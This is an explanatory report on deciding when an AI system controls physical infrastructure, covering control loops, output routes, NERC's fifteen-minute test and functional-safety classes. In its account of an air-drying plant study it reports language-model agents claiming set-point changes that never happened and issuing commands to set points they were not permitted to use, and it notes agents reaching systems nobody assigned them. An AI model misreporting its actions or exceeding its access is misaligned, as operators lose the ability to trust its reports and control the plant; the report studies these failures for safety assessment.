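# Deciding when an AI system is in control of physical infrastructure

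## What it means to control a plant, a grid or a fleet

Power stations, water works, factories, pipelines and railways run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and drive physical equipment. AI systems now take part in this work. Some forecast demand or warn that a pump is wearing out, and a person decides what to do. Others change temperatures, pressures or flows directly, with or without an operator watching.

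Product descriptions often leave unclear whether a buyer is getting a system that makes recommendations or one that makes automated decisions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports Honeywell's announcement of a platform that works by "making recommendations and automated decisions", with a live proof of concept at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi. The two differ greatly in a control room, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how industrial control works.

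### One tank, one valve

A water tank that supplies a small town is a simple example of a control loop. The tank is 5 metres high, and the water company wants the level kept at 3 metres, which is called the set point. People draw water from the tank, and a valve on the inlet pipe lets more in. A sensor measures the level. A controller compares the measurement with the set point and calculates how far to open the valve, and an actuator, here a small motor, moves it. The level changes and the sensor measures it again. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the control loop in the same terms in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, as sensors, controllers and actuators that together manipulate a physical process.

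The water level in a tank rises at a speed equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the floor area. Suppose the floor area is 50 square metres, the water is 2 metres below the rim, and 100 cubic metres an hour flow both in and out, so the level holds steady. At night the town's use falls to 60 cubic metres an hour. If the inlet valve stays where it was, the level rises by 40/50, or 0.8 metres an hour, and the tank overflows after two and a half hours. A valve that follows a fixed setting or a timer regardless of the level runs in open loop.

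In closed-loop mode, the controller uses the measured level to adjust the valve. A simple rule could let in 100 cubic metres an hour, plus 100 more for each metre the level is below the set point and minus 100 for each metre above it. As the level rises, the inflow falls until it matches the outflow of 60 cubic metres an hour, which happens at 3.4 metres. Engineers usually add a term that keeps adjusting the valve until no error remains, which brings the level back to the set point of 3 metres. NIST also lists a manual mode, in which people do all the controlling by hand.

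When a tank's level is controlled in closed loop, nobody approves the individual valve movements. A person sets only the target level, which is 3 in this example. Any person or software that can change that target can fill or empty the tank without operating the valve directly.

### The layers above the valve

A refinery or a grid has many such loops. NIST notes that one loop can supply the set point for another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Where the equipment is spread over a region, as in a power grid or a pipeline, a control centre may poll its remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds and send them new set points. A railway control centre has the same structure, with a system that monitors the track sections and can order a train to stop before it enters a flooded one.

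Engineers commonly sort the layers using the Purdue Model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, used it in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI is used.

| Level | What sits there | At the tank | AI uses in the agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, valve motor | Source of data for training models |
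| 1, local controllers | Small rugged computers that each run part of a process | The controller that holds 3 metres | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2, control room | Operators' screens and supervisory software | The screen where an operator types the set point | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to staff |
| 3, site operations | Scheduling and stored plant data | Tonight's filling plan for all the tanks | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
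| 4 and 5, company planning | Business systems | The company's plan for buying electricity | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes |

An AI system's level alone is a poor guide to how much control it has over the equipment. A purchasing plan made at level 4 moves valves if software copies it into the site schedule and from there into the set points. But a model that runs inside a level 1 controller and only raises an alarm doesn't move any equipment.

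A separate safety system sits beside this stack. The equipment is the tank, pipe and valve, and the ordinary control system holds the tank's level. The safety system acts only when a measurement crosses a danger threshold. The tank's safety system is a float switch at 4.5 metres that shuts a second valve on the inlet. NIST describes such systems as often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in one does not disable the other, though some newer designs combine the two. Standards such as IEC 61508 specify how reliable the safety system must be.

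The December 2005 accident at the Buncefield depot, north of London, shows what each part is for. Petrol was flowing into Tank 912. *Buncefield*, the account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major accident hazards, describes a gauge that showed the level on a control-room screen, with three alarms, and an independent switch that should have closed the pipeline valves. At 3:05 in the morning the gauge stuck. The alarms relied on the same gauge, so they didn't sound, and the staff were used to relying on them. The switch didn't work because the installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position; they seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and in that time the control room had no signal that anything was wrong. The explosion that followed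 injured more than 40 people.

### Three ways to connect the same model

An AI system's relation to the equipment can be advice, supervised automation or autonomous control. Advice is AI output that changes nothing physical unless a person takes a separate action. In supervised automation, the equipment acts on the AI's output while a person monitors it and can intervene in time. In autonomous control, the equipment acts on the AI's output and no person is both monitoring it and able to intervene in time.

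Suppose the water company buys a model, trained on years of the town's water use, that outputs the best set point for the tank every hour. In the first month, the operator reads the number on a screen, thinks about tomorrow's weather, and types 3.6 into the controller or leaves it at 3. The model's output is advice, and it would still be advice if the screen had an "approve" button, since nothing would move until someone pressed it. Research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid, gives reason to check whether the operator is still exercising any judgement by the fortieth press.

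In the second month, the company lets the model set the controller's target level directly. One night a faulty reading leads the model to set a target of 6 metres, a metre above the rim. The controller opens the valve fully, to 200 cubic metres an hour. With the town drawing 60, the level climbs 2.8 metres an hour, and from 3 metres it reaches the rim in about 43 minutes. This is supervised automation, because an operator who is watching the level and can switch the controller to manual within a few minutes can act well before the water reaches the rim.

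In the third month the company stops staffing the control room at night and sends alarms to a technician who lives an hour away. The model, the wiring and the number are unchanged, but the tank is now under autonomous control after ten in the evening. The float switch at 4.5 metres will probably prevent the flood, but it does not change the category, because the categories depend on what a person can do. Buncefield, which involved no AI, suggests that having someone in the room is not enough, because a person watching a frozen display cannot intervene.

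The agencies use only two categories: passive AI, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for approving changes, and active AI, which directly influences control. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Other scales of automation have more categories. The three used here depend on two facts that an assessor can check on site: whether a person has to act before the equipment does and, if not, whether a person could still stop it.

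### What changes when the controller has learned its job

Machines have acted without human permission for most of a century, and nothing here is an objection to that. In *Taking a Look Back at Control*, Pitt describes a 1951 refinery project in Asia whose government backers asked the American designers to take out most of the automatic controls, so that thousands of people could work reading gauges and turning valves. The designers studied the request and replied that it was impossible. In March 1959 a computer went online at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. It adjusted 19 parameters every hour and raised the conversion of propylene to gasoline from 80% to 91%.

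Early process computers mostly changed set points on separate controllers, so the plant kept running when the computer was off. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a recollection of computing at a paper company, describes how the controllers' knobs turned by themselves in a mill's control room as an IBM 1800 changed the set points. In 1962, ICI went further at a British soda ash works, where a computer operated 90 control valves. Other process companies held back from giving a single machine direct control of everything, partly because they feared it would fail.

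So control without human approval is not new. One difference is that people can read a conventional rule and calculate by hand that the tank will settle at 3.4 metres. A learned model has no such rule to read. The agencies also warn that its accuracy can drift as the plant changes, and that language models can give different outputs for the same input because developers usually build in some randomness.

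The larger difference is that AI takes over work previously left to human operators. Conventional automation covered the situations its designers had foreseen, and plants kept operators for the rest. *From Detection to Action* (2026) starts by noting that many process plants still depend heavily on human expertise in unforeseen conditions. AI agents, software that can decide on and carry out actions, are now meant to do this work, as in two recent designs. In *OperAItor* (2026), agents interpret alarms and trends, draw up a recovery plan and turn it into the commands an operator would give. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) constrain the language model more tightly by requiring each of its proposals to pass an external check before anything reaches the equipment.

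The use of generative AI in operational technology is recent. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, found no explicit examples of it, although older predictive models had long been in use across critical infrastructure. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change set points on a working air-drying plant in South Korea. The plant's ordinary controller still ran the control loops, and the agents could reach it only through fixed software. That software checked that each command addressed a permitted set point, stayed within a range, and respected limits on the size and frequency of changes.

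In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target band. The other two runs started from an unusually warm chamber, so they are little evidence of whether the target was within reach. The software blocked 25 of the 61 commands it received, 15 of them because they named a set point the agents weren't permitted to use in that run. Joo and Kim had deliberately not told the agents which set point they could use, so some of this was trial and error. The tank controller can't experiment in this way because it has only one valve.

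The agents' messages are the more awkward finding for anyone supervising such a system, because in at least four of the runs the agents reported set-point changes that had never happened. In one, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. A supervisor therefore has to rely on the plant's own instruments and the log of commands that went through, rather than on the agent's messages.

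### What hangs on the answer

Whether an AI system counts as being in control affects what an owner has to do. In their voluntary guidance, the agencies already recommend more safeguards where AI acts directly, such as extra points where a person can step in. Laws and sector rules impose binding duties based on their own definitions, so an owner who misjudges whether the system is in control may be looking at the wrong rules.

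What counts as control also affects who must be present. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, in an experiment they describe as a first for the United States. Once power can change without anyone operating the console, someone has to decide who should still be there and what their job is.

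Several parties can share responsibility for harm. After Buncefield, regulators found fault with the company that designed the switch, the firm that installed it and the site's management, and the criminal case ended with sentencing in July 2010. An AI supplier adds another party. The agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety" but do not specify which humans. A participant in the workshop behind Crichton and colleagues' report called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives pass among themselves.

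Finally, people may need to take operations back from the AI. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites an industry coalition's figure that only 15% of survey respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. That figure covers manual operation for any reason, and a plant that loses its AI does not necessarily have to go fully manual. In the tank example, the company can disconnect the model and the old controller will keep the level at 3 metres. This fallback mode remains available only as long as the company maintains the controller and employs someone who remembers how to set it. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes these skills.

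An assessor can take the questions in an order that lets each answer narrow the next:

1. Where does the AI's output go, and does it reach a set point or an actuator without a person's action in between?
2. Does the AI sit in the ordinary control system or in the safety system, and could it weaken the safety system from outside?
3. Who decides: does a person choose, approve, or merely hold a veto?
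4. Could that person notice a fault, decide and stop the equipment before harm occurs?
5. Do the operators really judge what the AI puts out, or do they wave it through?
6. Which duties follow under AI law, and under the rules of the sector?
7. Has anything changed since the last assessment, in the software, the staffing or the habits of the control room?

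## Tracing the AI's output to the equipment

An AI system can affect equipment by several routes at once, so the assessor starts by listing them all. For each route, the assessor then asks whether, and how soon, the equipment would behave differently if the AI's output changed and no person acted.

For "how soon", the record should give both the time until the equipment first moves and the time until harm. At the water tank, a set point of 6 metres moves the valve within seconds, but the water takes about 43 minutes to reach the rim. An operator therefore has almost no chance of stopping the command before the valve moves, but a fair chance of stopping the water before it overflows.

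An AI's output can also fail by freezing or stopping. A model that crashes sends no wrong numbers, but the equipment may still depend on the numbers it has stopped sending. The assessor therefore repeats the test with a wrong output, a frozen output, and no output.

### The routes

| Route | At the water tank | Does the equipment change if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen message | "Suggested level: 3.6 metres" appears beside the gauge | No |
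| Pre-filled command | The entry box already holds 3.6 and the operator presses "send" | No, unless a timer sends it |
| Written set point | The model writes 3.6 into the controller | Yes, within seconds |
| Direct actuation | The model drives the valve motor itself | Yes, within seconds |
| Edited control logic | The model rewrites the rule that the controller follows | Yes, but sometimes much later |
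| Forecast read by scheduling software | Software turns the model's demand forecast into tonight's set points | Yes, at the next scheduling run |
| Suppressed alarm | The model hides a high-level alarm that it rates as false | No, but a person who would have acted does nothing |
| Binding instruction | A technician has to open a valve whenever an app orders it | No, but the technician has no choice |

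A screen message is advice as long as only people read it. A pre-filled command is also advice, but the assessor should check for a countdown. If the software sends the command automatically unless someone cancels within 60 seconds, the route works like a written set point with a short delay.

Written set points and direct actuation give the same result on the first test, since both move the valve in seconds. With set points, however, a controller between the model and the valve can reject any value above 4 metres, and it keeps holding the last target if the model crashes. If the model drives the motor directly and crashes, the valve stays where it was. The tank is then in open loop and can overflow when the town uses less water at night, even if every command the model sent was correct.

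Edited control logic is harder to test because its effect may not show until conditions change. Suppose an AI coding tool revises the tank controller's program and gets one sign wrong, so that the valve opens further as the level rises. While the town draws exactly 100 cubic metres an hour, the level stays at 3 metres and nothing looks wrong. At night use drops to 60, the level starts to rise, and the valve lets in more and more water. The tank would overflow in about an hour if the float switch failed. An assessor who tried the new program only at midday would have passed it, so this route needs testing across the range of conditions the plant can face.

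CISA and ASD's ACSC expect suppliers to sell more devices with built-in AI that can design and change how equipment is controlled. Where AI updates control logic, the agencies recommend adding points where a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state triggers human intervention.

Forecasts are easy to leave off the list because a forecast seems like mere information. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes using machine learning to make forecasts more accurate and to give operators recommendations in real time. The recommendations go to people, but a forecast may go to people, to other programs or to both, so the assessor has to find out which programs read it.

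Suppose the water company's scheduling software reads the model's demand forecast each evening and sets the tank's overnight target level to 4 metres if the forecast for the morning is heavy, or to 2 metres if it is light, to save on pumping. One evening the model wrongly predicts light demand, so the software sets the target to 2 metres. Between seven and nine the next morning the town draws 250 cubic metres an hour, but the inlet can supply at most 200, and the tank runs dry by nine. The model produced only a prediction, but the valve responded to it within minutes, and the tank ran dry some ten hours later without anyone acting in between.

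The simple form of the test misses suppressed alarms. An alarm doesn't move the valve itself, but suppressing it can stop a person from closing the valve. For any AI that filters, ranks or delays alarms, the assessor therefore also needs to ask whether someone who would otherwise have acted would now do nothing. At Buncefield, a stuck gauge kept the alarms silent while petrol rose in the tank, and an alarm filter can cause the same silence even when the gauge works. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed. False alarms are also a problem, since they distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. If an AI-generated alarm triggers a shutdown automatically, it is in effect a command and should be classed as direct actuation.

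Binding instructions raise a similar difficulty. The technician who opens the valve takes a separate action, so the app's output still counts as advice under the definition used here. But a technician who must comply, and who sees only the order and not the readings behind it, contributes little more than a motor would. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, describes field inspectors whose augmented-reality glasses connect to VoltWrite, a generative AI platform built by the Dairyland Power Cooperative. To tell whether the text on the glasses is a suggestion or an order, the assessor has to read the inspectors' work rules and ask what happened the last time somebody declined to follow it.

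### Labels, accounts and one-way links

The assessor traces the output in both directions. The forward trace follows it from the AI to every program, file and person that receives it. The backward trace starts at the valve. The assessor lists every program and user account that can write to the valve's controller, then works back to whoever or whatever uses them. The backward trace is more likely to reveal a route that nobody intended.

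Product labels are a poor substitute for either. Dairyland presents VoltWrite as a secure, in-house model that avoids the risks of public ones, but that description covers only where the data goes, not what equipment the output can move. A tool labeled "decision support" may have a setting, off at delivery, that lets it write set points. The network level is an equally poor guide, since the agencies' table puts both anomaly spotting and load balancing in local controllers.

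Owners may not know that they have bought AI. Stewart and colleagues describe three ways it reaches a utility: its own staff build it, it comes inside a purchased tool, or it sits in a device at the edge of the grid, such as a smart meter. Smaller utilities mostly buy their AI, and they often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change the product. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to use the contract to require details of AI features, a list of the software's components, disclosure of where the models run, and the right to switch AI features off. They also warn that an opaque product can hide functions that make outside connections or alter engineering workflows. An owner who can't get this information can still do the backward trace, which needs no help from the supplier.

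Assessments go wrong most easily over user accounts. Say the water company wants its model to read the tank level, and a busy engineer gives it the night operator's login. The product only displays the level, but the login also allows set points to be changed, so a software update or a configuration mistake could turn the display into a controller without anyone touching the wiring. The log would then show the night operator making the changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that an AI system appear in the logs under its own identity, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. For each account, the assessor should record what the AI does with it now and everything the account would permit.

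AI agents make the gap between these two more serious. In 2026, agents reached computer systems that nobody had assigned to them. If Joo and Kim's agents at the South Korean air-drying plant had held an operator's login, nothing would have stopped the commands that the fixed software blocked.

Some people in the power industry have suggested giving AI agents the access that staff receive after a background check and security training. A February 2026 opinion piece on Energy Central, a power industry website, rejects the idea, arguing that nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure that a fix will last. Nobody can fully audit an employee either, so this argument would also rule out giving employees access. A narrower and stronger objection is that background checks and training courses were designed to assess people, and passing them would reveal little about software.

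The agencies published their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), on 3 December 2025. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom followed it with guidance specifically on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers the design, deployment and operation of agents, including those in critical infrastructure. CISA's announcement (2026) lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than its owner gave it, among the new risks. For the trace, a list of the agent's permissions on the day of installation is therefore only a lower bound on what it may reach.

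Network design can remove a route from the AI to the equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer arrangements in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. Where data has to cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a monitored holding area. If the tank's readings leave through a link that physically carries traffic in one direction only, a model on the far side can't write a set point through that link, regardless of software. Its output has to return some other way. The output is advice if it returns through a person who reads it on a screen, but not if an engineer copies a nightly file across on a memory stick and the scheduling software loads it automatically.

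Many owners will want the AI to write back, because the savings depend on it. The agencies' advice to limit active control without a human in the loop then applies. They give this advice for safety reasons and because an AI system may respond too slowly for the equipment it is controlling. The assessor can test for late outputs in the same way as for other changed outputs.

All of this testing can begin away from the live plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to more realistic set-ups with real hardware attached. On such a set-up, the assessor can replace the model's output with an absurd value, make sure nobody touches the controls, and record which commands reach the actuator. An hour of this can answer questions that a vendor's diagram would leave open.

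### Fifteen minutes on the North American grid

Mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid define "how soon" as a specific length of time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and the US energy regulator, FERC, approves them and can enforce them. NERC's cyber security standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse would quickly harm the grid. Their basic unit is the "BES Cyber Asset". BES stands for Bulk Electric System, which is roughly the high-voltage network and the large power stations connected to it.

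NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) gives the wording now in force. A BES Cyber Asset is a programmable electronic device that "if rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused would, within 15 minutes" of working, working wrongly or failing to work when required, "adversely impact one or more Facilities, systems, or equipment". This applies only to facilities, systems or equipment whose loss when needed "would affect the reliable operation of the Bulk Electric System". Utilities can't take redundancy in the affected facilities into account when judging the impact.

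The fifteen minutes start when the device operates or fails, so the definition can include equipment that is mostly idle. A protective relay, which opens a circuit breaker during a fault, may do nothing for a year. It is still included, because the fifteen minutes start when a fault occurs and the relay has to work.

An advisory AI system on a server in a utility's control room recommends which lines to switch when one is close to overload. The server is a programmable electronic device, so the first condition holds. In this example, an intruder alters the tool so that it recommends disconnecting a heavily loaded line. The operator follows the recommendation four minutes later, and the neighbouring lines overload. The harm occurs well within fifteen minutes, but only because the operator acted on the recommendation. Under the no-action test, the tool is advisory. Whether it is a BES Cyber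 Asset depends on how one reads the definition.

On a narrow reading, an AI system with no real-time connection to the equipment isn't in control of it. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* holds that a system in the field affects the grid within fifteen minutes because it is connected to a device such as a circuit breaker or a voltage sensor, and that a system with no such real-time connection falls outside the standards. This reading is easy to apply because the assessor looks for a live connection.

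However, the wording requires an adverse effect within fifteen minutes of misuse, not such a link, and it doesn't exclude effects that pass through a person. The narrow reading is also hard to reconcile with its own example, a voltage sensor, which moves no equipment. The sensor counts because operators and software act on its measurements. By the same reasoning, a tool whose recommendations operators follow within minutes should count too. A utility that leaves such a tool out of scope should be able to show that its operators check each recommendation against other information before they switch anything.

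Small changes to the tool would make its status clear on both readings of the definition. If it ranked transformers for replacement next year, tampering with it would cause no harm within fifteen minutes, so the definition would not cover it. The definition would cover a tool that sent the switching commands itself.

The two tests can also differ in the opposite direction. Software might use an AI forecast to set tomorrow's charging plan for a large battery, with no one approving the plan. The battery follows the plan automatically, so the software is doing more than giving advice. But if a bad plan leaves the battery empty only the following evening, the harm comes many hours after the error, and the forecasting server may well fall outside NERC's definition even though the battery's own controller falls inside it. NERC's test concerns how quickly and how seriously the grid would be affected,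 and it applies equally to a simple relay and a learned model. An owner therefore can't conclude, from the fact that a tool is not a BES Cyber Asset, that a person reviews its output before the equipment acts on it.

In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a revised definition that adds virtual machines, which are software copies of a computer that share one physical server. Under the new wording, which becomes mandatory in 2028, an AI tool that runs as one virtual machine among several will need its own assessment. The Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the mandatory date as 1 April, but the formula in FERC's order, the first calendar quarter to begin at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, seems to give 1 July. Utilities may adopt the new standards early on fixed dates, the first of which was in late November 2026, so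 an assessor should ask which version a utility is using.

Neither version fits AI that runs in someone else's data centre. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) that the existing standards assume that the utility owns and controls the hardware. Meeting notes from NERC (2025) show its drafters trying out a definition that applied the same fifteen-minute test to a cloud service instead of a device. By mid-2026 the drafters had changed the wording to "cyber services or systems". In the commentary *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?*, Alrich, a long-time observer of the standards, supports keeping the fifteen-minute test but objects that the draft defines neither "service" nor "system". An earlier drafting team left "programmable" undefined, and utilities and auditors argued for years over which devices it covered.

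Alrich doubts that the cloud standards will take effect before 2030. Until they do, a utility that rents its AI from a cloud provider can trace the AI's output to the first device on the utility's premises that receives it, and apply the fifteen-minute test to that device.

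## Locating the AI relative to the safety system

After identifying which equipment the AI can move, the assessor determines whether the AI could cause or worsen an accident that the plant's safety system exists to prevent. An AI may run a plant all day without having any part in the safety system, and it may weaken that system without moving any equipment.

Engineers call this field functional safety. Its basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calls it the manufacturers' standard. The process industry's version, IEC 61511, is for the companies that design, own and run plants. For example, a manufacturer certifies a shutdown controller to IEC 61508, and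 the refinery that buys it builds and maintains a shutdown system under IEC 61511.

### Control and protection

IEC 61508 starts from the "equipment under control", the machinery or plant where the hazards are. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard arises. The float switch and its valve perform the water tank's safety function.

Engineers first work out what could go wrong with the equipment and its ordinary controls, and how often. They compare that risk with the level the company or the law allows, then add safety functions to reduce it to that level. Adding an AI to the ordinary control system therefore changes the initial risk in this calculation, even if the safety functions stay the same.

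Some plants don't have this separation. Lundteigen notes that where safety depends on controls that operate continuously, as in railway signalling and many machines, those controls fall under functional safety. A signalling system that keeps two trains apart both controls the trains and protects them, so an AI inside it is inside the safety system.

Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably it must work. IEC 61508 uses one measure for functions needed less than once a year on average, and another for functions needed more often or all the time.

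| SIL | Probability of failing when needed (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

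A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a particular function, not to a whole plant or product. It also determines how strictly engineers must design, program and test, because its failure figures leave out some kinds of failure, such as certain design mistakes. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

### More accidents from an AI with no safety role

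A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act. In Lundteigen's basic formula, the yearly accident rate equals the number of demands a year multiplied by the probability that the function fails when needed.

Suppose the tank's float-switch system fails once in 100 demands, and the ordinary controls let the water reach 4.5 metres once in ten years. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. The company then installs an optimising AI that fills the tank higher at night, when electricity is cheap. The water now reaches 4.5 metres once in two years, so the tank overflows 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. The AI performs no safety function and the float switch works as well as before, but overflows are five times as frequent.

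To get back to the old rate, the company could improve the float-switch system until it fails only once in 500 demands, which is in the SIL 2 band. It could also set the AI to keep the water lower. An AI that controlled the level better than the old controller would reduce the risk. For example, one demand in 50 years would give 0.0002 overflows a year.

The formula uses the probability of failure given a demand, and an AI can change that number too. Suppose the company replaces the float switch with an alarm setting on the gauge that the AI reads. If one in 20 demands is caused by a gauge fault that also disables the protection, the probability of failure rises from 0.01 to about 0.06. With a demand every two years, the tank overflows about once every 34 years. An assessor should therefore list every sensor, valve, power supply and network that the AI's control loop shares with the safety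 function.

Maintenance advice can have a similar effect. Staff test safety functions at intervals to find hidden faults, and for a simple device, doubling the interval roughly doubles the average probability of failure. If a maintenance model recommends testing the float switch every two years instead of every year, and the company agrees, the expected number of overflows roughly doubles. A person has to change the schedule, but the model's advice still affects the safety function.

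Waiting for the float switch to act is a poor way to detect a higher demand rate. Even if demands average one every two years, there is a 37% chance that none will occur in the AI's first two years. The company would learn more by counting how often the water passes 4.2 metres and comparing the count with records from before the AI was installed.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sets out a way to classify AI relative to safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it as an Indian standard. The scheme combines a usage level, which describes what the AI does, with a technology class, which describes how far engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. The examples in this table do not come from TR 5469.

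| Usage level | Where the AI is | Infrastructure example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where the function can make automated decisions using AI | A learned model watches a boiler's flame and shuts off the gas when it detects that the flame has gone out |
| A2 | In the safety system, but with no automated decisions by the function using AI | A model inside a pipeline's shutdown system reports that a pressure sensor is wearing out |
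| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A coding tool helps write the program that stops a turbine when it spins too fast |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the function can't make automated decisions | A coding tool helps write the program that records tests of the turbine's stop valve |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser chooses the water tank's set point |
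| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and controls on its behaviour | A head-office model estimates next year's electricity bill from readings sent over a one-way link |

Most AI that runs infrastructure belongs at level C or D, and suppliers have a reason to prefer D. Level D requires the AI to have no impact on the safety function, so it isn't enough for a supplier to show that its optimiser has no connection to the float switch. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the tank's optimiser does. Level C also includes AI that adds protection beyond what the plant needs, such as a camera that looks for leaks in a building that already has enough gas detectors.

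The technology classes depend on how engineers can develop and check the AI:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand can qualify, and so can a learned one if engineers can analyse and verify what it learned.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough.
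- **Class III:** existing standards don't suffice, and nobody knows a set of extra methods that would.

A single product can contain more than one class. The ordinary code libraries beneath a neural network can be class I while the trained network is class II or III. The combined table in TR 5469 has the same entries for every level from A1 to C:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Can it learn in service? |
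|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply an appropriate set of requirements, based on existing concepts and additional methods | No suitable set of properties and methods known in 2024 | No, only during development |
| D | Apply the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | Same as class I | Same as class I | Yes |

The table therefore offers no known method for an opaque optimiser at level C unless engineers can find enough additional checks to move it into class II or isolate it well enough to reach level D. Because of the restriction on learning, the table also doesn't cover a level C optimiser of any class that retrains itself every night on the tank's latest data. Elsewhere, TR 5469 is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses such systems at levels A to C.

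The usage levels don't measure how much a person supervises the AI, so even an advisory model is at level C if its suggestions lead operators to keep the tank fuller. TR 5469 grades automation on a separate scale, which runs from no automation through assistance and several degrees of automation to autonomy. It reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goals or operating domain without outside control. The tank's night-time arrangement is autonomous control in this report's sense, but on the TR 5469 scale it would count only as high or full automation.

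Sources differ on how much a human supervisor reduces risk. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, hold that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. TR 5469 warns that a person in the loop may not reduce risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice takes over because they can't see why the automated car is driving so carefully. An owner who relies on human override to avoid a SIL should have to show that the override works, including that operators respond to alarms in time.

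### A fixed limit around a learned controller

Engineers can use an AI that nobody can fully verify by surrounding it with something they can verify. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on a draft of TR 5469, outlines three options. A monitor can switch to a simpler conventional controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. Several AI models can vote. Or a conventional program can keep the AI's commands within a safe range, a design known as a safety cage or supervising constraint.

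At the tank, the simplest cage replaces any set point above 4 metres with 4 metres. It would have blocked the 6-metre set point the model output after a faulty reading. An assessor can check this rule in a few minutes without knowing anything about the model, because the same limit applies to every command. The limits also have to be wide enough for the AI to be useful, and a cage that allowed only set points between 2.9 and 3.1 metres would leave it almost nothing to optimise.

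A cage is harder to design when equipment responds slowly. Suppose the AI controls the valve directly, and the valve takes 12 minutes to close from fully open because closing it faster could burst the pipe. The cage signals the valve to close when the water reaches 4.4 metres. If the valve is fully open and the town is using no water, another 20 cubic metres flow in while it closes, raising the level by 0.4 metres to 4.8 metres, well above the float switch.

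To keep the water from passing 4.5 metres, the cage would have to act at 4.1. But with the valve half open, only 5 cubic metres would flow in during closing, so the cage could wait until 4.4. A good cage therefore uses both the water level and the valve's position. Control engineers have a general method for such calculations. It uses barrier functions to mark out the states from which the equipment can still stay within safe limits under stated worst-case conditions. TR 5469 notes that these regions are usually conservative. A barrier doesn't actively steer the equipment back towards safety, but engineers can use it to trigger a conventional controller that does.

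In this example, the cage guarantees that the AI's commands won't push the water past 4.5 metres, provided that the gauge is right, the valve closes as expected and conditions are no worse than the assumed worst case. A gauge stuck at 3 metres would defeat the cage, so protecting against that fault requires giving the cage its own gauge. A limit on high water also doesn't stop the AI from emptying the tank, so each hazard needs its own limit. Within those limits, the AI can still waste electricity or wear out the valve.

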